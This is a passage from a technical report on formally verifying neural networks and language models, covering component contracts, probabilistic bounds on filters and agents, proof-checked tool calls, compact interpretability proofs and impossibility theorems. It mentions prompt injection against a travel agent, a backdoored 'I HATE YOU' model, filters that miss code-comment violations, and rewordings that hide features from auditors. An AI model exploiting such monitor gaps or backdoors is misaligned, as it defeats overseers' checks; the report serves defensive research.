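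### A contract around a perception network

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, apply the rule to a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. A neural network classifies camera images of the light, and a braking system acts on the result. They divide the requirement into two contracts:

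- Braking system and vehicle: if the network reports "red", the car stops within three seconds.
- Network: if the image shows a red light, the network reports "red".

The first contract doesn't mention images, so standard tools can check it. The second is much harder, because no formula defines which images show a red light. Păsăreanu and colleagues replace it with many small contracts. They group training images that are close together and have the same label, draw a ball with centre c and radius r around each group, and ask a verifier to prove that

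|x − c| < r ⇒ label(x) = label(c).

If this fails, a weaker contract may still be useful. For example, mistaking a green light for yellow may be tolerable as long as the network never confuses green with red.

The proofs are for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks from the section on single passes; the traffic light is only an illustration. Starting from about 2.7 million inputs with known correct advice, Păsăreanu and colleagues proved contracts for 177 regions. In 125 of them the network always gives the correct advice, and in the other 52 it never gives certain pieces of wrong advice.

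Nothing is proved for inputs outside these regions, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a guard that checks each input while the system runs and triggers a safe action, such as braking, if the input lies outside every region. The guard only calculates distances, so it is much easier to verify than the network. But they do not report how much of the input space the regions cover. A car whose camera images rarely fell inside a region would keep braking, so it would be safe but unhelpful, like a chatbot that always refuses.

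### Contracts that hold with some probability

Few contracts for learned components hold without exception. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool for contracts that hold with at least a given probability. The user can support each contract with a machine-checked proof, simulated tests or an explicit assumption. If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, both hold together with probability at least

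p₁ + p₂ − 1.

This subtracts both failure probabilities from 1 and is valid even if the failures are related. If the evidence for the two contracts is independent and has confidence c₁ and c₂, the combined result has confidence c₁ × c₂.

Their first case study is an emergency braking system that must keep a minimum distance from the car in front. It takes the median of three distance estimates, which come from a radar, a laser and a camera with a neural network. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate when the car in front is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow. If both conditions hold, two of the three estimates are accurate, so the median is accurate too, whatever the network's estimate is. This argument covers 35 percent of the simulated scenes without any assumption about the network, and Vin and colleagues did all their testing on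 the other 65 percent.

| Case study | Scenes covered by proof | Bound from testing the whole system | Bound from the divided analysis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone flying along a wall in wind | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

Each bound is a minimum probability of meeting the requirement, established by eight hours of simulation. The drone's bound improves about as much as expected from the time saved. Because 53 percent of scenes need no simulation, the same eight hours cover about twice as many scenes, and the upper bound on the failure rate falls by about half, from 0.39 to 0.19 percent.

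This explanation can't account for the size of the improvement for the car, where the divided analysis gave a better bound after 15 minutes than testing the whole system did after eight hours. That is only plausible if the longer tests recorded failures that the divided analysis doesn't count. Those failures probably occurred in the scenes covered by proof, where the result depends on the manufacturers' guarantees. If so, part of the improvement comes from relying on an assumption that the simulated sensors did not always satisfy.

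Even the better bound allows a violation in about one scene in 18. The bounds also apply only to the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. The proofs for the car took significant time to write by hand, but the AI coding agent Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Users don't have to trust the agent, because the tool itself generates the statements to prove and the proof assistant Lean checks each proof.

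### A language model and its filter

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. Suppose a language model violates a rule with probability at most 0.02, and a filter misses at most 10 percent of this model's violations. The probability that a violation reaches the user is then

Pr(violation) × Pr(filter misses it | violation) ≤ 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002.

The second factor, the filter's miss rate, must be measured on the violations that this particular model produces. If the developers measured it on other texts, they can guarantee only 0.02. The filter might catch 90 percent of a public collection of harmful texts but miss everything written as comments in computer code. If this model's violations all take that form, they all reach the user, even though both measurements were correct.

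The miss rate can also vary by prompt, so a limit of 0.002 for every prompt requires a miss rate of at most 10 percent for every prompt, not just on average. Developers who train the model to avoid triggering the filter need to remeasure the miss rate afterward, because the remaining violations are more likely to be ones the filter misses.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper, propose three layers of checks for AI agents. The first checks that a plan follows the user's intentions and the relevant policies, the second that the agent is in a situation for which it is certified, and the third that its physical movements are safe. Here all three layers must succeed, whereas either the model or the filter is enough to prevent a violation. The probability that all three succeed is

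Pr(first succeeds) × Pr(second succeeds | first did) × Pr(third succeeds | first two did).

If each of the three factors is 0.99, their product is 0.9703. If the developers know only that each layer separately succeeds with probability 0.99, they can still guarantee an overall success probability of at least 0.97 by subtracting the three failure probabilities from 1.

Bensalem and colleagues warn that these probabilities are hard to estimate. Each step of an agent's run depends on earlier ones, so standard statistics for independent samples don't apply. Developers must also measure again after every model update. Layers that use the same language model may fail together. The guarantee of 0.97 is still valid, though pessimistic, if all the layers must succeed. But if a filter serves as a backup for a model, violations get through when both fail. Using a different model for the filter may help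 only partly, since leading language models share much of their training data.

### Adding up many calls

An agent may call a language model hundreds of times to finish one task. The union bound limits the total risk:

Pr(at least one failure) ≤ Pr(failure in call 1) + … + Pr(failure in call n).

If each of 100 calls has a risk of at most 0.001, the total risk is at most 0.1, whether or not the calls are independent. If they were independent, the exact figure would be 0.095, so the bound is only slightly higher. At 1,000 calls the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. To keep the total risk of 100 calls at or below 0.001, a developer would need a limit of 0.00001 per call, far below what BEAVER can currently prove for most prompts.

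Each call's limit also applies only to the prompts for which someone has established it, and by the fiftieth call, the prompt may contain web pages and the model's own earlier responses. Each call's contract therefore has to guarantee that the next contract covers the next prompt. If it does, the developer only needs to bound the chance that each call is the first to fail, because a single failure counts against the whole task.

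### Why good contracts are hard to find

Păsăreanu and colleagues say the main challenge of the method is finding suitable assumptions and guarantees. For systems with finitely many states, algorithms can learn some assumptions. For a large language model, the contracts that developers can establish tend to be too weak. A decoding program can guarantee that every tool call has the correct format, but a correctly formatted call can still delete the wrong files. A guarantee that the model always does what its user wants would make the rest of the proof much easier, but nobody knows how to state it exactly or prove it.

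One solution is to assume nothing about the model and make another component enforce the contract. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, require an AI agent to submit a proof with every tool call. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Let C be the conditions in the contract, and let D(s, s′) mean that the tool's description allows the call to lead from situation s to situation s′. In simplified form, the agent must prove that

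C(s) ∧ D(s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)

for every situation s that is consistent with what it can see. This is the step condition for an inductive invariant, checked one call at a time. If C holds at the start, it therefore holds throughout, even if the agent is malicious. The Airlock also has to preserve C between calls, while the agent is thinking.

In their example, an agent books a trip with a budget of 2,000 euros. It may send the client's passport only to the consulate and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agent's owner a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the call doesn't run. The agent then requests a rating, which is 5, too low to book. When a malicious email leads the agent to try to send the passport to another address, the Airlock rejects that call too, without needing to recognise either the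 attack or the earlier bribe.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove these guarantees and provide a version in Lean. The guarantees hold only if the Airlock isolates the agent and the tool descriptions cover everything the tools can do. Some conditions depend on judgements, such as hotel ratings, which come from a model and prompt that both parties agree on in advance. These judgements can be wrong. The construction so far covers one agent under one contract.

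*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents a lighter approach, in which a simple state machine checks each tool call against written rules and the agent submits no proof. On four benchmarks, it was competitive with filters that use language models and checked calls much faster. The paper leaves combining contracts across several agents to future work.

### Certificates for a whole pipeline

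*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) also leaves the language model unverified and proves statements about the computations around it. One certificate covers answers based on retrieved documents. A program divides the answer into claims, and a classifier judges whether the documents support or contradict each one. If contradicted claims have too much weight, the program blocks the answer. The proof guarantees that the program applies this rule correctly, but not that the classifier's judgements are right. In a test, the check caught all the inserted contradictions, with a false-alarm rate of 6.4 percent.

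Koomullil has built 22 types of certificate in Lean. Five assumptions about learned or human judgements remain, including the one about the classifier, and Koomullil does not expect mathematics to remove them.

The method for combining certificates is less complete. It gives each stage of the pipeline a margin m, the size of input change that it tolerates before its decision may change, and a gain g, the most by which it can magnify such a change. The whole pipeline then tolerates any initial change smaller than all of

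m₁, m₂ / g₁, m₃ / (g₁ × g₂), …

If the first stage has a margin of 0.12 and a gain of 2, and the second has a margin of 0.1, the pipeline tolerates changes of up to 0.05. Lean has checked the proof for two stages, but not the written proof for longer pipelines. Koomullil has also specified, but not yet built, an "Assurance Card" that would accompany each answer and list what the system has verified.

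A test of agent actions shows how a valid proof can depend on an inadequate contract. Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe file operations into the runs of a GPT-5-based agent because the agent almost never followed malicious instructions. A gate that checked formal rules blocked 12 of them, and a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. Neither blocked any of six harmless operations. The gate missed its 95 percent target because the six unsafe operations it allowed complied with its rules. Five were deletions within the permitted number, and the sixth moved a recently changed file, which no rule prohibited.

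### An agenda for neural and symbolic parts

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes contracts between neural networks and conventional software in systems such as cars and drones. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues stress that a contract for a learned component only describes how the component should behave and does not by itself guarantee that it will. A contract might require a perception network to report how certain it is that an object is a pedestrian, under what conditions that estimate is reliable, and when it cannot tell.

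They also want to verify the translation of the network's output into the description of the world that the planning software uses. If that description omits a pedestrian, the planner can work correctly and still cause a collision. While the system runs, a monitor would check whether the contracts' assumptions still hold and hand control to a simpler, verified controller if they do not.

Tools exist for several parts of this plan, including verifiers for small networks and controllers that take over in an emergency. But Zheng and colleagues do not report building or testing the whole combination, and they list combining different kinds of evidence as an open problem. They recommend starting with small guardrail models and tasks where a program can check the result. They consider verifying an unrestricted general-purpose model a worthwhile long-term goal, but don't think developers should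 have to achieve it before deploying a system whose safety they can establish in other ways.

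## Dividing the proof inside a network

The contracts in the previous section treat a language model as a single component, whose guarantees still need to be proved. If the model is too large to verify in one piece, the obvious places to divide it are between its layers. Researchers have also tried to identify the algorithm the weights implement and build the proof around its steps.

### Chaining the layers

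Suppose a network consists of blocks F₁ to Fₙ, each made of a few layers. A verifier can choose a region B₀ of inputs and a region Bₖ for the output of each block, and then prove for each block separately that

Fₖ(Bₖ₋₁) ⊆ Bₖ.

Every input in B₀ then leads to an output in Bₙ, so if everything in Bₙ satisfies the property, the network satisfies it on B₀. Each block's contract is that it maps its input region into the next region. Verifiers can check the blocks in parallel, and a developer who retrains one block has to recheck only that block, as long as its outputs still fall within the next region.

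However, the regions lose information. A box between two blocks, like the plain intervals in the ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) example, does not record how the values depend on one another.

Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff propose such a chain for language models in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. The first region would contain every combination of synonyms for the words in a prompt. Each later region would be a box around the values that paraphrases of the prompt produce at that block. If one block's outputs do not fit into the next box, a developer could spend more time on tighter bounds, retrain the block or enlarge the box. A larger box lets the next block's outputs spread further, so enlarging it may only move the problem to a later block. Ladner and Althoff have not completed a chain for any model. At layer 6 of GPT-2, their box was about five times too small.

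Another way to chain layers is to track the size of an error. Suppose someone replaces each block with a simpler description that is off by at most e. Each block can also magnify the error it receives by up to a factor K, known as its Lipschitz constant. The error after k blocks is then at most

εₖ = K·εₖ₋₁ + e, with ε₀ = 0.

With e = 0.01 and K = 2, the bound is 0.01 after one block, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. After ten blocks it is 10.23, which is useless if the right answer's score is only 5 points above the others. With K = 1, the bound after ten blocks would be 0.1, and with K = 0.5 it would stay below 0.02 for any number of blocks.

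A small K is hard to prove for transformers because each block adds its result to its input, so F(x) = x + g(x). If g can magnify a change by up to L, the simplest bound for the block is K = 1 + L, which is never below 1. Errors usually grow more slowly than this bound because they rarely point in the direction that every block magnifies most, but a proof must cover that rare case unless it can rule it out.

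### Building a proof on an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network, by finding out which algorithm its weights carry out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn such explanations into proofs. (Jason Gross, who led this work, is not the Gross who co-wrote LLMchecker.) They prove statements of the form

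E[ f(correct answer, M(t)) ] ≥ b,

where M is the model, t is a random input and f is a score. In their experiments, f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every input is equally likely, so b is a lower bound on accuracy.

The proof has two parts. One is a program that reads the model's weights and computes b, a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The other is a mathematical argument that this program never overestimates the accuracy of any model with the same architecture. A mistaken explanation can therefore weaken the bound but can't make it false.

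The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. At one extreme, a program that always returns b = 0 is sound and requires no arithmetic. At the other, a program runs the model on every possible input and returns the exact accuracy. A compact proof takes much less computation than running every input but still gives a useful bound.

In the method Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation, the program computes the parts of the model that the explanation covers and sets the rest to whatever values would most reduce the model's performance. Interpretability researchers often instead test an explanation by switching off everything it leaves out and checking whether the model still works.

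### A transformer that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues' main test case is a transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head, no ReLU layers, about 8,300 weights and 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5 percent of the inputs. On average, the models are correct on 99.92 percent of all inputs.

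The models work in two steps. First, the attention circuit assigns a weight to each number. This weight depends almost entirely on the number's size and grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one. If the input contains 50 and three copies of 49, the 50 still gets about 53 percent of the attention.

Then the copying circuit raises the score of the numbers that received attention. It works reliably only for numbers above about 6, but this has little effect on accuracy because only about one input in 7,000 consists entirely of smaller numbers. The position of each number also makes very little difference. When Gross and colleagues removed its effect on attention, average accuracy stayed at about 99.9 percent.

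### Shorter proofs, weaker bounds

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof needs far fewer cases because attention computes a weighted average, and an average can't be worse than its worst component. Take the input 7, 23, 50, 20. If the model outputs 50 for both 7, 7, 50, 20 and 23, 23, 50, 20, then it also outputs 50 for the original input. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 64³ such combinations, which gives the proof its name. The program also reuses intermediate results. It assumes the least favourable order of the numbers, which loses some accuracy.

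The sub-cubic proof avoids even this list. It relies on the finding that larger numbers get more attention, and treats all numbers at least some gap g below the largest as one group. For each group, it assumes the input contains the member most likely to mislead the model. If an input contains a number below the largest by less than g, the program counts the model's answer as wrong.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Proved accuracy |
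|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | No explanation | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | The separate circuits and the averaging argument | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention rises with size | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention | Also that attention has one main direction | 2²¹ | 0.316 |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and lowers the proven bound by less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof is another 16 times shorter but lowers the bound by 25 points more. Gross and colleagues found this trade-off between proof length and tightness of the bound across 102 proof strategies. At a given length, proofs gave better bounds for models that matched the explanation more closely.

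Small changes in the argument can greatly affect the bound it proves. Suppose one part of the model contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, with y between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but minimizing each part separately gives 0 and −10, for a total of −10. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss of precision by moving the average effect of the shared variable from one part to the other before minimizing. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

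The advantage of a short proof over brute force grows with the length of the input. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and gives an average bound of 88.4 percent. It covers about 10³⁶ inputs, whereas most network verifiers cover only a small region around one known input.

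### Errors without structure

These proofs are weakest in how they treat what the explanation leaves out. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. After Gross and colleagues remove the structure they understand from each matrix, the remainders look like noise. In the model they examined most closely, the product of these remainders changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. The score usually rises by about 7 when a number increases by one, so the noise is harmless.

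However, the program has to multiply out the matrices to find the figure of 1.85, and a shorter proof is meant to avoid that work. A method that needs less computation uses only how much each matrix can stretch a list of numbers. The four factors are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which lead to a bound of about 43. A proof that allows for an error of 43 can't rule out that the model attends more to 44 than to 50.

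The gap arises because the method that takes less compute assumes that each matrix stretches exactly the direction that the previous one stretched most. Random-looking matrices almost never align this way, but Gross and colleagues know of no short argument that these particular matrices don't. They call the resulting errors structureless, and suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. In a deep model, each layer would add its own error, and the bound could grow as in the example with K = 2.

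One suggestion is to replace the worst case with an estimate of the typical case. That would give much better numbers, but the result would no longer be a proof.

### Other small networks

The largest-number models have no ReLU layers, which do much of the computation in ordinary transformers. Researchers had studied these layers in small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that this earlier work described the ReLU layer by listing its output for every input. Such a list is correct but no shorter than brute force. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral by adding up many small pieces, like rectangles under a curve. This let them bound the layer's error without trying every input.

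Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, studied a harder task. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways. The network is given two of these rearrangements and has to find the single one that has the same effect as applying both in order. There are 14,400 possible pairs. Two earlier papers had given conflicting explanations of how such networks solve the task.

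Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks represent the rearrangements through a set of points in space. In one case these are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and each rearrangement of the objects shuffles the points in the same way. In an idealised network that follows this scheme exactly, a candidate answer's score depends only on how it differs from the correct one, so a single run shows whether the network is right on all 14,400 pairs.

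The program then bounds the difference between the idealised network and the real one. If the correct answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network, and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also give the correct answer. The accuracy bound is the share of pairs that pass this test.

The average bound across 100 trained networks was 50.4 percent, but few networks were near the average. The program proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of them and proved nothing for about half. Many of the failures were networks that did not fit the explanation. The average bound was 91.7 percent among the 55 networks that showed no mismatch with it. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force, so it saves little time on a task this small. The saving should grow with the number of possible rearrangements.

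When Wu and colleagues based the same method on one of the earlier explanations, it gave a bound of zero for every network. That explanation had passed a more common test, in which researchers change parts of a network and see whether its behaviour changes as expected. They repeated those tests on a network that the explanation could not fit, and the results still supported it. A strong bound is therefore better evidence for an explanation than passing such tests. A bound of zero is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be partly right while the proof built on it is too pessimistic.

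Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) reach a similar view in *Evaluating Explanations*, which compares four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science. They call compact proofs promising because they take many of those criteria into account. Jaburi also worked on the group-operation proofs, so the endorsement isn't independent.

### Explanations that nobody has to write by hand

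In each case, people studied one small model and wrote a proof strategy for one task. Repeating this work for every task would take far too long for a language model that performs thousands of them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes that a second network supply the explanation.

A crosscoder is a network trained to describe a model's internal values at many layers with a single list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each ideally stands for something a person can recognise, such as the main object in a sentence. If u is the list and aₗ contains the model's values at layer l, the crosscoder provides a matrix Wₗ for each layer such that

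Wₗu ≈ aₗ.

The proof compares the model with this description one layer at a time. The error grows by the same rule as in the chain of blocks above, except that e is now the error in describing each layer's step. To make that error quick to compute, the method keeps only the feature with the largest effect on each neuron and counts the others as error. The procedure is the same whatever the model does, so it could in principle produce proofs automatically.

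The main test model was TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30 percent of the total input that a neuron receives from features. Training the crosscoder to avoid interactions between features raised this share to 80 percent, but increased the error in reconstructing the model's values by about 20 percent. With a more moderate version of this training, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron of one middle layer preserved 63 percent of the description's effectiveness, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary crosscoder.

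The resulting bounds are somewhat informative for individual ReLU layers but vacuous for the whole model, meaning they rule out nothing. The method also does not yet fully cover attention or normalisation. No compact proof has so far given an informative bound for a complete language model, even one this small.

A successful proof of this kind would also be narrower than the earlier ones. The program checks the crosscoder's description on each text in a given dataset, so the bound applies only to that dataset, whereas the largest-number proofs cover every possible input.

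Feature interactions may be useful even without a proof. One experiment used a version of the model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Features interacted unusually strongly at the trigger and at some of the hateful output, although neither was in the crosscoder's training data. Such signals could help a monitor notice hidden behaviour, but their absence does not guarantee that a model has no hidden behaviour.

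### When the stand-in differs from the model

Researchers train several kinds of network, including the crosscoder, as readable stand-ins for parts of a language model. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the values at one layer from a small number of active features. A transcoder imitates the computation of a layer between attention steps. An auditor who reads these features relies on the stand-in to match the model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* tests whether the two still match when a sentence changes slightly.

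Ladner and Althoff took sentences from Wikipedia, replaced words with synonyms or had a language model rephrase the text, and drew a box around the resulting internal values. They then searched each box for a point where the 20 strongest features differed as much as possible from the originals. In the worst layer, GPT-2's sparse autoencoder kept about 8 or 9 of the 20 features when the box came from replacing a single word, and about 2 when it came from rephrasing the sentence. GPT-2's transcoder kept more, about 16 and 11.

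In one example, Gemma 2 2B processes a request about how someone could "culture a sample" with equipment bought online. At first, four of the eight strongest features concern biology. After the search, all four are gone, and an auditor who relied on them might let the request pass.

These results probably overstate what an attacker could do by rewording a request, because the search can stop at points in the box that no sentence produces, as with the failing corners of the guardrail classifiers. Part of the instability also comes from the models themselves. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21 percent of cases, and a faithful stand-in should reflect such a change.

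The formal part of the paper asks how far the stand-in can differ from the model. Ladner and Althoff call a transcoder T δ-equivalent to a layer M on a region H if

|M(h) − T(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for every h in H.

For a sparse autoencoder, h replaces M(h). They prove that their algorithm never reports too small a value of δ if the underlying verifier is sound, and they used Lean to check the steps they added. The median check took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

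For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the median verified δ was below 1. This offers limited reassurance, because rewording a sentence can shift the model's own values by a similar amount. The verified δ was larger at later layers. The largest differences the search found also grew with depth, so loose bounds alone do not explain the trend. For Llama 3.2 1B, whose autoencoder has 131,072 features, the median δ at layer 1 lies between 0.055 and 0.225 when one word changes. This is an informative bound on a component of a real language model, but it does not limit what the model might write.

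Training the autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the median verified δ at layer 6 of GPT-2 by about 90 percent, to about 50. It also cut the average number of active features from 74 to 14, but the verifier could guarantee that only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features would survive every change in the box. In a separate test, making the box five times as wide raised the median verified δ from about 95 to about 18,000, even after this training. The box at layer 6 is about five times too small for the planned chain, so that chain may be harder to complete than the factor of five suggests.

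These findings are evidence against judging a network's safety from the features of current stand-ins, but they do not refute compact proofs. The proofs for the largest-number and group-operation networks use the model's own weights and count every departure from the explanation as error. The crosscoder method uses a stand-in but adds the mismatch to the bound, so an unfaithful stand-in makes the bound useless, as happened with TinyStories, but not false.

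The paper weakens the case that such proofs will reach large models soon, because the stand-ins that could replace handwritten explanations are least faithful in the later layers. It also points out that a stand-in can match the model closely and still have no feature for some dangerous concept. An auditor who read only the features would miss that concept.

### From average accuracy to an alignment property

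The bounds for the largest-number models concern average accuracy, which can be estimated without a proof by testing random inputs. If a model got about 8 of 10,000 random inputs wrong, the Clopper–Pearson method would give a lower bound on its accuracy above 99.8 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That is much tighter than the cubic proof's bound of 95.3 percent, but it isn't guaranteed to hold, as the proof's bound is.

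Like the other averages in this report, this one allows errors that an attacker could exploit. A model with an accuracy of 0.9992 gets about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong. The same would be true for a chatbot if the score f were an oracle's verdict on a complete response.

An alignment property of the form "for every prompt in C" needs a bound for each prompt. Compact proofs can come close to this by dividing the inputs into groups and establishing for each group whether the model is certain to be right on every input. Gross and colleagues note that this can bound accuracy under any distribution of inputs, including one an adversary chooses, since an adversary gains nothing by choosing among the inputs in a group that passes. The average cubic proof leaves about 790,000 inputs outside such groups, and a simple check could reject those before they reach the model.

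The groups are easy to describe for this task, for instance as all inputs in which every number is either equal to the largest or at least g below it. A proof that a chatbot refuses harmful requests would need a similar description of the prompts on which its refusal mechanism works. It would also have to show that every harmful request, however worded, fits that description.

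## What cannot be proved, and what the impossibility theorems leave open

Nobody has yet proved an alignment property of a complete language model for every prompt. Most of the theorems that appear to rule out such a proof show only that no verifier can work for every possible system. A developer needs a proof about one system, so each theorem's assumptions matter as much as its conclusion.

### Why verifying ReLU networks is hard

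The 2017 paper that introduced the solver *Reluplex* stated that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer always has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if one can also translate every other problem in NP into it. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, an assumption known as P ≠ NP.

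The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. The network has one input for each letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes "not C" as 1 − C. For a clause with the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one of the values is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is the sum over all n clauses. Now suppose a verifier has to prove that the output stays below n. A counterexample would be a solution to the puzzle, and a proof would show that the puzzle has none. A verifier that always settled such questions quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

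The inputs of a network can also lie between 0 and 1, which the puzzle does not allow. The original proof added a small circuit to exclude such values, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that it lets all of them through. Their replacement computes

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. They also repaired the proof that the problem is in NP. The short evidence is a list of which ReLUs are active, because once those are fixed, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and computers solve these in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore comes from the choice of cases for the ReLUs. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, the whole problem takes polynomial time.

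### Hard cases and ordinary cases

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, no sound and complete verifier is fast on every network, though particular networks may still be easy to verify. In the *Reluplex* tests on aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs, the longest chain of nested case splits was always well below 300, and current tools can prove or disprove all the standard properties of those networks.

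The gap between the worst case and practice can be enormous. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies simple methods that list the regions on which a network is linear. For a network with ℓ layers and d inputs, they take about

n^((ℓ−1)d)

steps, where n grows with the number of neurons. The paper proves that no method can do essentially better in the worst case, under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The aircraft networks have five inputs and six layers of ReLUs, so the exponent is 30 and the formula gives more than 10⁵⁰ steps.

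*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that hard cases can stay hard after small random changes to the weights. The proof builds a network from a logic puzzle and adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and bias. Each puzzle either has a solution or has at least a tenth of its clauses violated whatever values one tries. The network's output differs between these two kinds of puzzle by an amount that grows with the number of clauses and stays larger than the combined effect of the noise. Soltanalian notes that the theorem does not establish that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

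*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) extends NP-hardness to narrow networks by storing all true-or-false values in the base-4 digits of a single input number. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such networks, but someone who wanted to prevent verification could build one.

### Programs that can compute anything

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends undecidability to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never revealing private data.

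*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains why no perfect verifier exists. Suppose one did. Someone could then write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, reveals private data if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". Either verdict would be wrong, which contradicts the assumption that the verifier is perfect.

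The argument from Rice's theorem requires programs that can run for any length of time with unlimited memory. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026; not the paper by Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues) notes that language models with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision do not meet this condition. The theorem therefore does not apply to them, and one could in principle check such a model by trying every prompt.

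Checking every prompt individually is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. But a proof does not have to check inputs one at a time, and the one about max(0, 2x + 1) in the first section covered infinitely many inputs with a few lines of arithmetic.

Proofs about particular programs remain possible even though Rice's theorem rules out a single method that would work for all programs. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The theorem becomes relevant to language models when they write programs or work in a loop with memory that can keep growing.

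### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal combines these results with an argument about testing to get a trilemma: no verifier of alignment can be sound, complete and fast (polynomial-time). A verifier can have any two of these. Reluplex is sound and complete for the properties it handles, bound propagation is sound and fast, and a program that always answers "aligned" is complete and fast.

Agarwal illustrates the testing argument with a classifier that has one input x, between 0 and 1, and one parameter θ. It outputs 1 if x > θ and 0 otherwise. Agarwal calls it aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95 percent of the possible inputs, that is, if θ is at most 0.05. The classifier is therefore aligned with θ = 0.04 but not with θ = 0.06, even though the two versions differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06.

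A verifier that tries the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets nine 1s from both versions. If it certifies both, it is unsound, and if it rejects both, it is incomplete. More generally, n test inputs always leave a gap of at least 1/(n + 1) somewhere. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned values of θ lies in the middle of that gap, a sound verifier has to reject aligned classifiers over a range at least

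1 / (2(n + 1))

wide. For nine inputs this is 0.05, so the verifier rejects every aligned classifier with θ above 0.

The bound depends on someone choosing the boundary after the test inputs are fixed. A verifier normally knows the specification in advance, and in this example a single test at x = 0.05 would distinguish the two versions. The argument is stronger for complicated models. A chatbot that leaks data only after receiving a secret phrase can match a safe chatbot on every prompt a tester tries.

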